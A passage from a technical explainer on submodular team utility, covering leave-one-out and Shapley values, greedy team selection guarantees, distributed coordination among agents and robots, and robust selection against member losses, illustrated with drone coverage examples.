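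Comparing each team's utility with the sum of its members' leave-one-out values is another weak check for submodularity. Bikhchandani and Mishra give the example of a firm that earns 2 with one worker, 2 with two and 3 with three. No team's leave-one-out values add up to more than the team earns, but the firm's utility is not submodular, because the third worker adds 1 after the second added nothing.

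### The leave-one-out trap

A leave-one-out value of zero means that the team can spare that member if everyone else stays. The team may not be able to spare several such members at once. Suppose a fourth drone, D, watches the same sites as A. The team utility is then 6, and the leave-one-out values are 0 for A, B and D and 1 for C. If the designer removes A, B and D, only C remains and the team utility drops to 2.

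Removing one drone at a time avoids this. After D leaves, A's marginal value rises from 0 to 2, so A no longer looks redundant. B still adds nothing and can go. A then adds 4 and C adds 2, so neither is redundant, and together they are still worth 6. The designer has to recompute the values after every removal, because each removal can make another drone essential. Whether it is wise to remove all the spare drones depends on how the designer plans for losses.

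Removing one of two or more exact duplicates from a team causes no loss, however important their work is. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) assume in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that a replica adds nothing to a team that already contains the original. If there are two copies, removing both reveals the loss. If there are three, the loss appears only when all three are removed, so tests that remove one or two members at a time can't distinguish an agent with two backups from one that does nothing useful.

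Ranking agents by a single score has the same weakness. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* constructs examples in which it fails. In one, a team has five places, and the 30 candidates form six groups of five duplicates. Including at least one member of the best group adds 1 to the team's value, and including at least one member of any other group adds 0.9. Every candidate's leave-one-out value is zero, so a ranking by those values is arbitrary. Shapley values, which average an agent's marginal value over all orders in which the team could assemble, give 0.2 to each candidate in the best group and 0.18 to everyone else. The top five are then duplicates of the same agent and are worth 1 together, while five agents from different groups could be worth 4.6, and this gap grows with the number of places.

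The paper's remedy is to group near-duplicates first and score each group as one unit. It also proves that leave-one-out scores are useful when duplication is limited. If the curvature is κ, the k agents with the highest scores are worth at least a fraction 1 − e^(−(1−κ)) of the best team of that size. For a curvature of 0.5, this guarantees only 39 percent.

High leave-one-out values are more reliable than low ones, so it is easier to identify agents the team needs than a group it can do without. If the utility is submodular, removing an agent from a smaller team lowers utility by at least as much as removing it from the full team, so an agent with a high value in the full team remains important whoever else leaves. Consistent with this, *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leave-one-out values identified bottleneck agents in teams of language-model agents about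 as well as methods that test many combinations, using between a half and a twelfth of the computation.

### Shapley values of the drones

Three drones can arrive in six orders, and each adds the sites that nobody before it was watching.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
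| C, A, B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The Shapley values add up to the full team utility of 6, while the leave-one-out values of 2, 0 and 1 add up to only 3. For coverage, a quick way to compute the Shapley values is to split each site's value equally among the drones that watch it, since each of those drones is equally likely to arrive first. B gets half the value of each of sites 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 1.5.

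B and C have the same Shapley value, but losing B leaves the team's utility unchanged, while losing C lowers it by 1. The Shapley value is therefore a way to divide credit, but a poor estimate of how much utility the team would lose if a member left. When a member leaves, the Shapley values of the others do change in the same direction as their marginal values. If A leaves, B's Shapley value rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The increase is half the overlap of 2 between A and B, because B joins after A in only half of the possible orders.

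Duplicates distort Shapley values without reducing them to zero. When D copies A, each gets about 1.67. Together they get 3.33, more than the 3 that A had alone, and B's share drops from 1.5 to 1.17. Han and colleagues prove that an agent in a submodular game can gain by posing as two, which matters if credit determines pay.

### Teams without diminishing returns

In an additive team, a departure changes nobody's marginal value, and losing two members costs exactly the sum of the two single losses.

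In a supermodular team, no pair has positive overlap, so when a member leaves, the marginal values of the remaining members fall or stay the same. Each of the two keyholders has a leave-one-out value of 1, and when one leaves, the other's marginal value drops from 1 to 0. Losing both reduces the team's utility by 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so here the sum of the leave-one-out values overstates the loss.

When a team has both kinds of pairs, the effect of a loss depends on who leaves. In the earlier example of two programmers and a tester, losing one programmer raises the other's marginal value from 0 to 3, because if the other left too, there would be no code and the tester would be useless. The tester's marginal value stays at 1 after the first programmer leaves and drops to 0 after the second.

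### When the survivors choose new actions

So far the survivors have kept their actions. If they can re-plan, the relevant quantity is V(S), the highest team utility that the agents in S can reach by choosing their actions together. If the team was following its best plan before it lost a member, re-planning never increases the loss in utility, because the survivors could keep their old actions.

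In the first section, drone B could either stay on sites 3 to 5 or move to sites 5 and 6. If C leaves and B stays, the team loses site 6. If B moves, A and B still cover all six sites. B's marginal value then rises from 0 to 2, whereas it would rise only to 1 with fixed actions. V is still submodular here, but re-planning can break this property, as in the earlier example of a team that must commit to one of two jobs.

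It can also break when each agent chooses its own action. Consider an invented example with identical agents and the same six sites. Every agent can choose any one of four actions:

- Y covers sites 1, 3 and 5.
- X1 covers sites 1 and 2.
- X2 covers sites 3 and 4.
- X3 covers sites 5 and 6.

| Agents | A best plan | Best achievable value | Added by the last agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | 3 | 3 |
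| 2 | X1 and X2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | X1, X2 and X3 | 6 | 2 |

The utility f is submodular because it is ordinary coverage, but V is not submodular, since the third agent adds 2 after the second added only 1. Action Y is the best choice for a single agent, but it overlaps with each of the other three actions at one site. Three agents can divide the sites without overlap by taking those three actions, so Y is no longer useful.

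Suppose one of the three agents leaves. Each agent was worth 2 before the loss. The two survivors can produce 4 together, and one alone could produce 3, so each survivor is now worth only 1. With fixed actions, each would still be worth 2. The joint-loss formula still holds if V replaces f, but the overlap is now 4 + 4 − 6 − 3 = −1. Losing two of the three agents therefore lowers team utility by 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, compared with 4 if the last agent had to keep its old action.

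This matters when the designer considers a replacement. If one of the three agents is missing, a replacement is worth 2. If two are missing, the first replacement is worth only 1 and the second is worth 2. A designer who judges replacements one at a time could reject the first, even though the two together are worth 3.

Re-planning can also change who is on the team. In an example from *Ascending Proxy Auctions*, a chapter on auction design, agent 1 can produce 2, agents 2 and 3 can produce 1 each, and no team can produce more than 2. An employer must pay agent 1 a wage of 1.7 and agents 2 and 3 a wage of 0.8 each. The employer does best by hiring agents 2 and 3, for a profit of 0.4. If agent 2 asks for a wage of 1, that profit drops to 0.2, and the employer does better by hiring agent 1 alone for a profit of 0.3. Agent 3 then loses its place, although its wage and output have not changed.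 It also loses its place if agent 2 leaves.

The two kinds of loss can be hard to separate in experiments. When Lu and colleagues remove a language-model agent and run the team again, the others keep their instructions but may receive different messages, so their actions can change. To avoid running the team again, Lu and colleagues also tried having a language model estimate how it would have done without the agent. On planning tasks in a Minecraft-based environment, these estimates disagreed with actual runs in 30 to 52 percent of cases, mostly by predicting success when the team failed. Such estimates therefore can't replace running the smaller team.

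### When re-planning keeps diminishing returns

The best achievable value still has diminishing returns in the assignment problem, where each agent does at most one job, each job takes at most one agent, and the team's utility is the sum of the values of the matches. Shapley (1958) proved in *Complements and Substitutes in the Optimal Assignment Problem* that two workers are substitutes for each other, as are two machines, while a worker and a machine are complements. Losing a worker therefore never lowers another worker's marginal value, even if everyone changes jobs afterwards, and losing a machine never raises it.

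The proof of the result for workers compares the best assignment for R+i+j with the best assignment for R, both drawn as lines between agents and jobs. Each agent and each job touches at most one line from each assignment, so the lines form separate chains and loops that alternate between the two assignments. Since i and j are not in R, each touches at most one line, which must come from the larger team's assignment. They can't be the two ends of one chain, because a chain between two agents has an even number of lines, so its first and last lines come from different assignments.

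Now swap the two assignments along i's chain only. This moves i to the smaller team's assignment and leaves j where it was, without changing the total value. The result is a valid assignment for R+i and another for R+j, so

V(R+i) + V(R+j) ≥ V(R+i+j) + V(R),

which means that V has no negative pair overlap.

Agents who can take several jobs must meet a stronger condition than submodularity. Economists call this condition gross substitutes. Suppose every job has a price, and an agent picks the set of jobs that is worth the most to it after subtracting their prices. *Are Gross Substitutes a Substitute for Submodular Valuations?* (2021) defines the condition as holding if raising some prices never forces the agent to drop a job whose price has stayed the same. The employer in the wage example, who chooses agents rather than jobs, violates this condition. Mathematicians call the same condition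 M♮-concavity ("M-natural-concavity"), and *Discrete Convex Analysis* (2022) gives the equivalence.

Suppose that a team divides a set of jobs among its members, and its utility is the sum of what each member produces with its own jobs. Milgrom proves that V is submodular in the set of agents if every agent's output satisfies gross substitutes. Roughly, an agent contributes what it makes of its jobs minus what the others would have made of them, and the proof uses prices for the jobs to represent that second amount. When an agent leaves, competition for the jobs falls, and under gross substitutes no price has to rise. The jobs that a remaining agent takes are therefore worth no more to the others than before.

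The condition is also necessary in the sense that if the possible agents include every agent with additive output and at least one who violates gross substitutes, some team drawn from them has a V that is not submodular. *Ascending Proxy Auctions* states this result for four or more bidders. An example from Maniyar, with tools in place of goods, needs only three agents. Agent 1 produces 2 if it has both of two tools and nothing otherwise. Agents 2 and 3 each produce 2 with one tool, and they need different ones. Together the three can produce 4 if agents 2 and 3 get their tools. If agent 2 leaves, the other two can produce at most 2, which agent 1 could produce alone, so agent 3's marginal value falls from 2 to 0.

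When identical agents share a menu, as in the six-site example, the condition must hold for f itself, as a function of the set of chosen actions. *Incremental-Decremental Maximization* (2025) states that adding actions one at a time, always taking the one with the largest marginal value, is then optimal at every team size. Each step adds no more than the one before, because the action it adds was also available at the previous step and would have added at least as much then. The best achievable value therefore has diminishing returns in the number of agents.

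A designer can check the condition with the same pair overlaps that test submodularity. Hajek gives the rule for monotone functions. No overlap may be negative, and for any three actions, the smallest of their three pair overlaps, all computed next to the same rest of the team, must occur at least twice. In the six-site example, X1 and X2 have an overlap of 0, while each has an overlap of 1 with Y. The smallest overlap occurs only once, so the rule fails. It also fails for the three agents in the wage example, who have the same overlaps of 0, 1 and 1.

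According to Hajek, the simple functions that satisfy gross substitutes include additive functions, functions for which only the best item counts, and functions that sort items into separate kinds and have diminishing returns in the number of each kind. A limit on how many items count preserves the condition. A cap on the total value preserves submodularity for monotone functions but may not preserve gross substitutes. Bikhchandani and Mishra show this failure with the same numbers as the wage example, whose utility is a sum capped at 2.

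Bikhchandani and Mishra cite a proof that gross-substitutes functions have measure zero among submodular functions, so a submodular function with randomly chosen values almost certainly fails the gross-substitutes condition. *Are Gross Substitutes a Substitute for Submodular Valuations?* shows that some submodular functions cannot even be approximated by a gross-substitutes function within any constant factor.

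V may still have diminishing returns when the condition fails, but they are no longer guaranteed. For example, the original three drones have overlaps of 2, 1 and 0, which break Hajek's rule. The best team of one is worth 4, the best team of two is worth 6 and all three are worth 6, so the gains still diminish, from 4 to 2 to 0. If the agents are identical, a designer can check for diminishing returns by finding the best plan for each team size, which takes ten optimizations for a team of up to ten. If the agents have different abilities, the designer needs one optimization for every set of survivors they want to compare.

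## Choosing members and dividing the work

The greedy method always takes the option with the largest marginal value. If a team's utility is monotone and submodular, this method yields at least 63 percent of the best possible utility when the designer picks a fixed number of members from a pool, and at least 50 percent when each agent picks one of its own actions. The 50 percent guarantee shrinks if agents can't see what others have already chosen.

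### Picking a fixed number of members

Greedy selection starts with an empty team. At each step, the designer computes every remaining candidate's marginal value to the current team and adds the candidate with the highest value, until the team has k members. Picking 10 members from 100 candidates this way takes 955 marginal values, whereas checking every possible team of ten would mean evaluating about 17 trillion teams. The designer can often skip most of the 955 calculations. Marginal values never rise as the team grows, so a candidate's old value is an upper limit on its current one. If one candidate's updated value exceeds the old values of all the others, the designer can add that candidate without updating the rest.

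To prove the 63 percent guarantee, compare the current team S with the best team of k members, whose utility we can call OPT. If all k members of the best team joined S, the utility would be at least OPT, because f is monotone. Under submodularity, their joint gain is at most the sum of their separate marginal values to S. At least one of them therefore adds (OPT − f(S))/k or more, and the greedy pick adds at least as much. Each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so the team Sₜ after t steps satisfies

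f(Sₜ) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵗ) · OPT.

*On the Team Selection Problem* (Vojnović and Yun, 2016) states the 1978 theorem of Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher in this step-by-step form. For t = k, the guarantee is 75 percent for a team of two, 70 percent for three and 65 percent for ten, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, for large teams. The formula also holds when t exceeds k, so picking 2k members greedily guarantees at least 86 percent of what the best k could produce.

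In the earlier example of three identical agents with a shared menu of four actions, greedy selection assigns Y to the first agent, which adds 3. Each of the other actions covers two sites, one of which Y already covers, so the second and third agents add 1 each. The total is 5, while the best plan (X1, X2 and X3) is worth 6.

The designer can also use the proof to check a finished plan without finding the best one. The best plan can exceed the current one by at most the sum of the k largest marginal values still available. In the example, only X3 would still add anything, and it would add 1, so no plan can be worth more than 6. The greedy plan therefore reaches at least 83 percent of the best, compared with the 70 percent that the theorem guarantees for three picks.

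### One action per agent

Agents often have different options, and a plan can include only one action for each. In greedy assignment, the agents choose in turn, each taking the action with the largest marginal value given the earlier choices. Call agent i's choice gᵢ and its action in the best plan oᵢ, and let G and O be the two complete plans. Then

f(O) ≤ f(O ∪ G) ≤ f(G) + Σᵢ f(oᵢ | G) ≤ f(G) + Σᵢ f(oᵢ | g₁, …, gᵢ₋₁) ≤ f(G) + Σᵢ f(gᵢ | g₁, …, gᵢ₋₁) = 2f(G).

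The first inequality uses monotonicity, and the next two use submodularity. The fourth holds because, when agent i chose, gᵢ added at least as much utility as oᵢ would have. The last sum is the total of the agents' gains in order, which equals f(G). Greedy assignment therefore yields at least half the best utility, whatever the order of the agents.

Gharesifard and Smith (2017), in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information*, prove a slightly stronger version of the result by induction. The best utility is at most f(G) plus the team's utility before the last agent chose, so f(G) is more than half the best utility whenever the last agent adds something.

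The guarantee cannot be higher than half in general. Suppose two sites are worth 1 each, agent 1 can watch either one, and agent 2 can watch only the first. If agent 1 chooses first and takes the first site, agent 2 adds nothing and the team gets 1 instead of 2. If agent 2 chooses first, the team gets 2. Because the order can matter this much, a designer who can compute plans quickly should try several orders and keep the best result. If all agents can choose from the same actions, the task is to pick n actions from one list, and the stronger guarantee of 1 − 1/e applies.

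Real agents usually have only estimates of their marginal values. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the same inequalities guarantee at least half the best utility, minus nε, where n is the number of agents. For ten agents whose estimates of a success rate can be off by two percentage points, nε is 20 points, though the team could lose that much only if nearly every error favoured the wrong action.

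The same method can divide a list of jobs among agents. The designer goes through the jobs one by one and gives each to the agent whose output would rise the most, given the jobs it already has. If each agent's output is monotone and submodular in its own set of jobs, the same proof applies with jobs in place of agents, and the total output is at least half the best possible. Researchers call this problem submodular welfare, and Santiago and Shepherd (2018) review it in *Multi-Agent Submodular Optimization*.

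An algorithm called continuous greedy raises the guarantee from 1/2 to 1 − 1/e, both for jobs and for agents with different options. It gives each action a probability, initially zero, instead of committing an agent to one action immediately. In many small steps, it estimates each action's marginal value to a randomly drawn set of actions and raises the probability of each agent's best action. It then turns the probabilities into one action per agent without lowering the expected utility. Dutta and colleagues point out that continuous greedy takes much more computation than the simpler methods.

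### When members overlap little

Both guarantees are stronger when the curvature κ is low. For choosing k members from a pool, the formula of Bian and colleagues given above becomes (1/κ)(1 − e^(−κ)) when the utility is submodular. Michele Conforti and Gérard Cornuéjols had already proved this result in 1984. When each agent takes one action, greedy assignment achieves at least 1/(1 + κ) of the optimal utility.

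| Curvature κ | k members from a pool | One action per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second formula follows from a small change to the proof above. The proof's first step allows for the greedy choices adding nothing to the best plan. With curvature κ, they would add at least (1 − κ)f(G) if the two plans share no actions. Then f(O) + (1 − κ)f(G) ≤ f(O ∪ G) ≤ 2f(G), so f(O) ≤ (1 + κ)f(G). Shared actions don't weaken the result, because the plans don't differ there.

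When agents have several actions, the relevant curvature is that of the utility over all agent-action pairs. If two agents have an option that does exactly the same thing, the curvature is 1 and the improvement disappears, even if they would never both choose it. The formula is therefore most useful for teams of specialists.

### What no efficient method can do

Two results show, under different conditions, that no efficient method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible value on every problem. The first concerns coverage, where an algorithm can read the complete list of items that each candidate covers. Gharesifard and Smith note that no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem can guarantee a better fraction unless P = NP. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists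 doubt but nobody has disproved.

The other result holds without that assumption for monotone submodular functions in general, when an algorithm can learn about f only by evaluating particular teams. Vojnović and Yun cite proofs that no such algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e with a polynomial number of evaluations, however much other computation it does. The idea is to hide a good team among so many similar ones that almost every evaluation gives the same answer whether or not the good team exists.

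Neither result rules out finding the best plan for a small team. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 possible plans, which a computer can compare directly if f is quick to evaluate. The limits also concern the hardest problems. A designer can use the check on finished plans to see how much a particular team could still gain.

### Deciding how many members to hire

If members cost money, the natural rule is to keep hiring the candidate with the largest marginal value until that value no longer exceeds the cost of another member. If each additional member costs at least as much as the previous one, hiring a group at that point wouldn't help either, because a group adds at most the sum of its members' separate marginal values.

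However, the rule can lead to the wrong team. Suppose there are four candidates, each able to do a different one of the four actions on the shared menu, and each costs 1.2. Under the rule, Y is hired first, for a profit of 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. Hiring then stops, because each of the others would add only 1, less than the cost of hiring them. The best team is the other three candidates, with a profit of 6 − 3.6 = 2.4.

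Vojnović and Yun prove how much profit the rule guarantees. Let a be the best team's utility divided by its cost. Greedy hiring earns at least this fraction of the best profit:

- 1 − ln(a)/(a − 1), if a is at most e (about 2.72)
- 1 − a/(e(a − 1)), if a is larger

The guarantee is 19 percent for a = 1.5, 31 percent for a = 2 and 54 percent for a = 5, and it approaches 63 percent as costs become negligible. It falls to zero as a approaches 1, because greedy hiring can miss more than a third of the utility, which can be the entire profit when costs are nearly as large as the utility. In the example with four candidates, a is about 1.67 and the guarantee is 23 percent, but the rule earns 75 percent of the best profit. If every member costs the same, the first formula holds for all a, which raises the guarantee from 59 to 74 percent for a = 10.

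Stopping at the first drop in profit can also be a mistake when agents re-plan, even if the designer finds the best plan at every team size. Suppose three identical agents are available, and each costs 1.2 and can choose any action on the menu. Profit is 1.8 with one agent, 1.6 with two and 2.4 with three. In such cases, the designer should compare all affordable team sizes.

Greedy hiring requires knowing each candidate's marginal value to the team so far, which an employer often can't measure. Vojnović and Yun also study choosing the k candidates with the highest individual test scores. Average performance, the obvious test score, can mislead when only the team's best attempt counts. Suppose there are three of each agent from the earlier example, the steady one that always scores 6 and the erratic one that scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. The steady agents have the higher average,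 but three of them are worth 6, while three independent erratic agents are worth 8.75. The best trio, one steady and two erratic agents, is worth 9.

The score they recommend is the expected output of a team of k independent copies of the candidate, which is 6 for the steady agent and 8.75 for the erratic one. For several standard models of team production, including best-attempt contests, choosing by this score guarantees at least one ninth of the best possible utility, whereas choosing by average performance in such a contest guarantees only 1/k. Vojnović and Yun compared the two scores on data from TopCoder, a platform for software contests, by repeatedly drawing ten workers at random and forming teams of up to four. On average, teams chosen by either score did nearly as well as the best team, but those chosen by average performance did noticeably worse in some draws. These results assume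 that candidates' performances are independent, so no individual score can show that two candidates tend to fail on the same tasks.

### When agents don't see all earlier choices

Greedy assignment requires each agent to know every earlier choice. Gharesifard and Smith study agents who see only some of these choices and pick whatever adds the most value to the ones they see. If no agent sees any other's choice, the guarantee drops from 1/2 to 1/n of the best plan's value, where n is the number of agents. In the shared-menu example, all three agents would take Y and cover three of the six sites. The bound holds because the team is worth at least as much as its best single choice, and the best plan is worth at most n times that.

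The agents can all revise their choices at the same time, based on what they saw in the previous round, and still end up with the same plan as if they had taken turns. The first agent's choice is final after one round, the second's after at most two, and so on.

*The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization* (Grimsman, Ali and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four agents and five targets. The best plan is worth 9, and greedy assignment with full information yields 8. When some links between agents are missing, agents 1 and 2 both choose the third target and agents 3 and 4 both choose the fourth, which yields only 6.

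Their theorem shows that the worst case depends mainly on α, the size of the largest group of agents who can't see each other's choices. The guaranteed fraction lies between 1/(α + 1) and 1/α. For some networks, the exact statement uses a fractional version of α, which can be slightly larger. The theorem improves on Gharesifard and Smith's earlier bound of 1/(n − ω + 2), where ω is the size of the largest group whose members are all linked. For eight agents in two fully linked groups of four, the earlier bound gives 1/6 and the newer one 1/3.

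The guarantee can also depend on which link is missing. In a network with three or more agents and only one missing link, it stays at 1/2 if that link is between the last two agents to choose, but falls to 1/3 if it is between the first two.

Suppose a designer can use only a limited number of links, each of which tells one agent what one other agent has chosen. Grimsman and colleagues prove that, with one exception, the best design splits the agents into groups of equal or nearly equal size and links everyone within each group. For ten agents, this gives the following guarantees.

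| Groups | Links needed | Guaranteed fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 single agents | 0 | 1/10 |
| 5 pairs | 5 | 1/6 |
| 3 groups of 3 or 4 | 12 | 1/4 |
| 2 groups of 5 | 20 | 1/3 |
| 1 group of 10 | 45 | 1/2 |

The exception is a budget of 44 links, which already gives 1/2 if the missing link is between the last two agents. Budgets of 20 to 43 links guarantee only 1/3, so links 21 to 43 do not improve the worst case.

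These bounds allow for any pattern of overlap, but a designer usually knows something about which agents duplicate each other's work. If agents in different groups never overlap, seeing the other groups' choices would change nothing, and the guarantee remains 1/2 for any number of groups. Agents who are likely to duplicate each other's work should therefore be in the same group.

A quick calculation can help to compare networks. Each agent in turn gets the smallest whole number that none of the agents it sees already has. The largest number used, divided by n, is an upper limit on the fraction that the network can guarantee. Gharesifard and Smith simulated 50 agents covering an area, using 100 random networks, and found a rank correlation of 0.92 between this limit and the networks' actual performance.

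### Agents that can't communicate at all

Agents that don't communicate can avoid the worst duplication by choosing at random from a good list. In *Cooperative Set Function Optimization Without Communication or Coordination*, Malkomes, Lu and colleagues (2017) consider n identical agents who each select up to k items from the same pool. Each agent computes the greedy list of nk items for the whole team and draws k of them at random, because if every agent ran greedy selection for only k items, they would all pick the same ones.

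On average, the team then achieves at least (1 − 1/e)², or about 40 percent, of the best possible value. One factor of 1 − 1/e comes from the greedy list and the other from collisions, since the chance that at least one agent draws a given item is at least 1 − 1/e. In the shared-menu example, the list is Y, X1 and X2, and three agents each drawing one action from it cover about 4.04 sites on average. They would cover 3 sites if they all took Y and 5 if they could see each other's choices.

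Malkomes and colleagues tested this method on Wikipedia, where agents had to choose pages that together link to as many other pages as possible. They used seven collections of pages and teams of 5, 20 or 80 agents, with each agent selecting 20 pages. Random draws from the greedy list achieved 64 to 91 percent of the result of greedy selection by a central planner. When the agents also adjusted the probabilities to favour more valuable pages, the range was 68 to 99 percent.

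The losses were largest for collections such as species pages, where different pages mostly link to different things. They were smallest for 80 agents choosing among tennis players' pages, which overlap so much that wasting a pick makes little difference. Collisions therefore reduce utility most when it is nearly additive, even though greedy assignment with full information is closest to the best plan in those cases.

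Random draws are necessary only because the agents are indistinguishable. If the designer can number the agents in advance and they all have the same information, each can compute the whole greedy plan and carry out its own part without sending a message.

### Robots and sensors

Teams of robots that explore, map or track targets are a major application of greedy assignment, because their fields of view overlap. Choosing in turn becomes slow for large teams, since the last of 96 robots has to wait for the other 95. Micah Corah and Nathan Michael reduced this delay by letting many robots plan at once, each ignoring some of the others' choices.

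*Distributed Matroid-Constrained Submodular Maximization for Multi-Robot Exploration* (2019) simulated teams of 4 to 32 robots exploring a cluttered space. With only two or three rounds of planning, the loss from redundant observations was close to zero, and planning was two to six times as fast as when the robots took turns. A 2021 paper by the same researchers, on tracking moving targets, extended the approach to 96 robots. Two to eight planning steps came close to the accuracy of fully sequential planning, and for the largest team the number of sequential steps fell by a factor of 24.

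A 24-fold reduction for 96 robots means that they plan in four steps, 24 at a time. The theorem of Grimsman and colleagues guarantees only 1/25 of the best utility in this case. The simulated teams did much better because robots far apart rarely observe the same thing, so most of the choices a robot ignored had little effect on its own marginal values.

*Communication- and Computation-Efficient Distributed Submodular Optimization in Robot Mesh Networks* (2025), by Zirui Xu, Vasileios Tzoumas and colleagues, presents a method in which each robot uses only information from and about its direct neighbours, so messages never have to travel across the whole network. In simulations with up to 45 robots and realistic radio speeds, the method made decisions up to a thousand times faster than competing algorithms with near-optimal guarantees, and covered more area on average. *Distributed Online Submodular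 Maximization under Communication Delays* (2026) considers agents that decide simultaneously while messages arrive late. *Optimistic Distributed Submodular Coordination with Applications to Multi-Target Tracking with Multiple Robots* (2026) applies distributed coordination to robots that follow several targets.

Designers also use greedy selection to place sensors. In an example from Malkomes and colleagues, five water-monitoring robots each measure acidity at up to five of 86 locations along a 60-metre stretch of a lake, and they can't communicate with each other. Random draws from the greedy list yielded 7.2 nats of information on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and adjusting the probabilities raised this to 7.4. The adjusted draws also covered more different locations, 17.6 on average instead of 15.8.

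### Agents that learn what to do over time

In the problems so far, each agent makes one choice. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, ICML 2026) extends greedy assignment to K agents that act over H steps. At each step, every agent is in some state, such as a position on a map, and chooses an action. The team then receives a shared reward between 0 and 1 that is a monotone submodular function of the agents' current state-action pairs.

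A policy specifies what to do in each state. The best joint policy may make each agent's action depend on the states of all the others, and the table that describes it grows exponentially with the number of agents. For five agents with 100 states and 5 actions each, the table has about 31 trillion entries per step. If each agent has a separate policy that depends only on its own state, the five tables have 2,500 entries per step in total.

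Chen and colleagues compute such policies one agent at a time. The first agent finds the policy that would earn the most reward if it were alone. The second agent treats that policy as fixed and takes its own expected marginal value to the first agent as its reward. It then solves an ordinary single-agent problem, working backwards from the last step. Each later agent does the same with the policies of all earlier agents fixed. Computing the expected marginal values exactly would take exponential time, so the algorithm estimates them from N simulated runs of the earlier agents.

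With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policies earn at least half of what the best joint policy earns, minus εKH, if

N = (1/(2ε²)) · ln(2K|S||A|H/δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the five agents above, with 20 steps, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is about 73,000 and the subtracted error is 1, out of a maximum total reward of 20. The proof has the same structure as the one for single choices. It adds the agents of the best team to the greedy team one by one, and bounds what each could add by what the corresponding greedy agent contributed.

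The result depends on independent transitions, meaning that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. Without this condition, a new agent could change where the earlier agents end up, and its marginal value would no longer simply add to what they already earn. Drones flying at different heights may satisfy the condition, but robots that block each other in a corridor don't.

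The reward function also treats two agents with the same state and action as one. This suits plain coverage, but not detectors that can miss an event, because a second detector in the same place still helps. To count both, the designer would have to include each agent's identity in its state, which makes the problem larger.

If the agents don't know how their actions change their states, they have to learn it by trying. For this case, Chen and colleagues add a bonus to the estimated value of actions that an agent has rarely tried, so that it explores them. They measure regret, here the total shortfall over T episodes compared with half of what the best joint policy would earn. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that grows only logarithmically with T, the regret is at most of order

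H²K|S|√(|A|T).

The bound on the average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The main term grows only linearly with the number of agents, although the number of joint actions grows exponentially. The main part of the paper contains theorems but no experiments, so it doesn't show how far above half the learned policies come in practice.

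## Keeping enough redundancy to survive losses

A team whose members avoid overlap gets the most utility from a fixed number of agents, but it may lose most of that utility when one of them drops out. Protecting a team against the loss of members usually reduces its utility while everyone is present.

Suppose a designer can afford only two of the three drones.

| Pair | Utility with both | Utility after the worst single loss |
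|---|---|---|
| A and C | 6 | 2 |
| A and B | 5 | 3 |
| B and C | 4 | 2 |

Drones A and C share no sites and together watch all six, but if A fails, only sites 5 and 6 stay under watch. A and B both watch sites 3 and 4 and together cover only five sites, but at least three stay under watch whichever drone fails. By choosing A and B, the designer gives up one site while both drones work in order to keep one more after the worst single failure.

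Overlap helps when it backs up a member whose loss would greatly reduce the team's utility, but overlap alone doesn't protect a team. B and C both watch site 5, yet this pair has lower utility than A and C while both members fly, and no higher utility after the worst loss.

A plan can also protect against losses without lowering the full team's utility. In the earlier example of identical agents with a shared menu, the plan X1, X2 and X3 has no overlap and is worth 6. Losing any agent leaves 4, which is the most that two agents can produce. The two goals conflict mainly when a few members account for much of the utility, as A does with four of the six sites.

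### Planning for the worst loss

The standard robust problem is to choose a team S of at most k members that maximizes

g(S) = min f(S \ Z), over all groups Z of at most r members of S,

where S \ Z is the team without the members of Z. The designer picks the team first, and then the r most damaging losses happen. This suits a designer who faces an attacker or has no reliable failure probabilities. It assumes that the survivors keep their actions, so it is too pessimistic for a team that can re-plan.

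A small problem needs no special method. Suppose six agents are chosen from 20 and one may drop out. Any loss leaves a team of five, so the designer can evaluate all 15,504 teams of five and use those values to work out the worst loss for every team of six.

For larger problems, greedy selection by f can fail badly. *Robust Submodular Maximization* (Bogunovic, Mitrović and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that can be applied to drones. Suppose one drone watches 100 sites, a second watches 99 of the same sites, and a third watches one site that neither of the others covers. Greedy selection of two drones takes the first and then the third, which together watch 101 sites. If the first fails, only one site is still watched. The first two drones together watch only 100 sites, but at least 99 are still watched after the loss of either drone.

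Greedy selection by g doesn't solve the problem either, because g is neither submodular nor supermodular. With r = 1, drone B adds 0 to an empty team, 3 to a team of A alone, and 2 to a team of A and C, so its marginal value first rises and then falls. At the first step every candidate adds 0, so greedy selection has no basis for choosing between them.

Orlin, Schulz and Udwani (2015), in *Robust Monotone Submodular Function Maximization*, prove an upper limit on the utility that a team of k members can be sure of keeping after losing r of them. If any r candidates are excluded, the limit is the utility of the best team of k − r members chosen from the rest. This holds because the losses could include every excluded candidate on the team, leaving only k − r others. With A excluded, the best single drone is B, which is worth 3. A and B keep 3 after the worst loss, so no other pair can do better.

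### Testing one target at a time

Krause, McMahan and colleagues introduced the first general method, SATURATE, in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, and published a longer version as *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (2008). The method takes a list of scenarios, each with its own submodular utility, and looks for a team that does well in the worst of them. To model losses, each scenario is a group of candidates that fail, and the team's utility in that scenario is what its remaining members produce.

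The method works as follows:

1. Pick a target c for the utility that the team should reach in every scenario.
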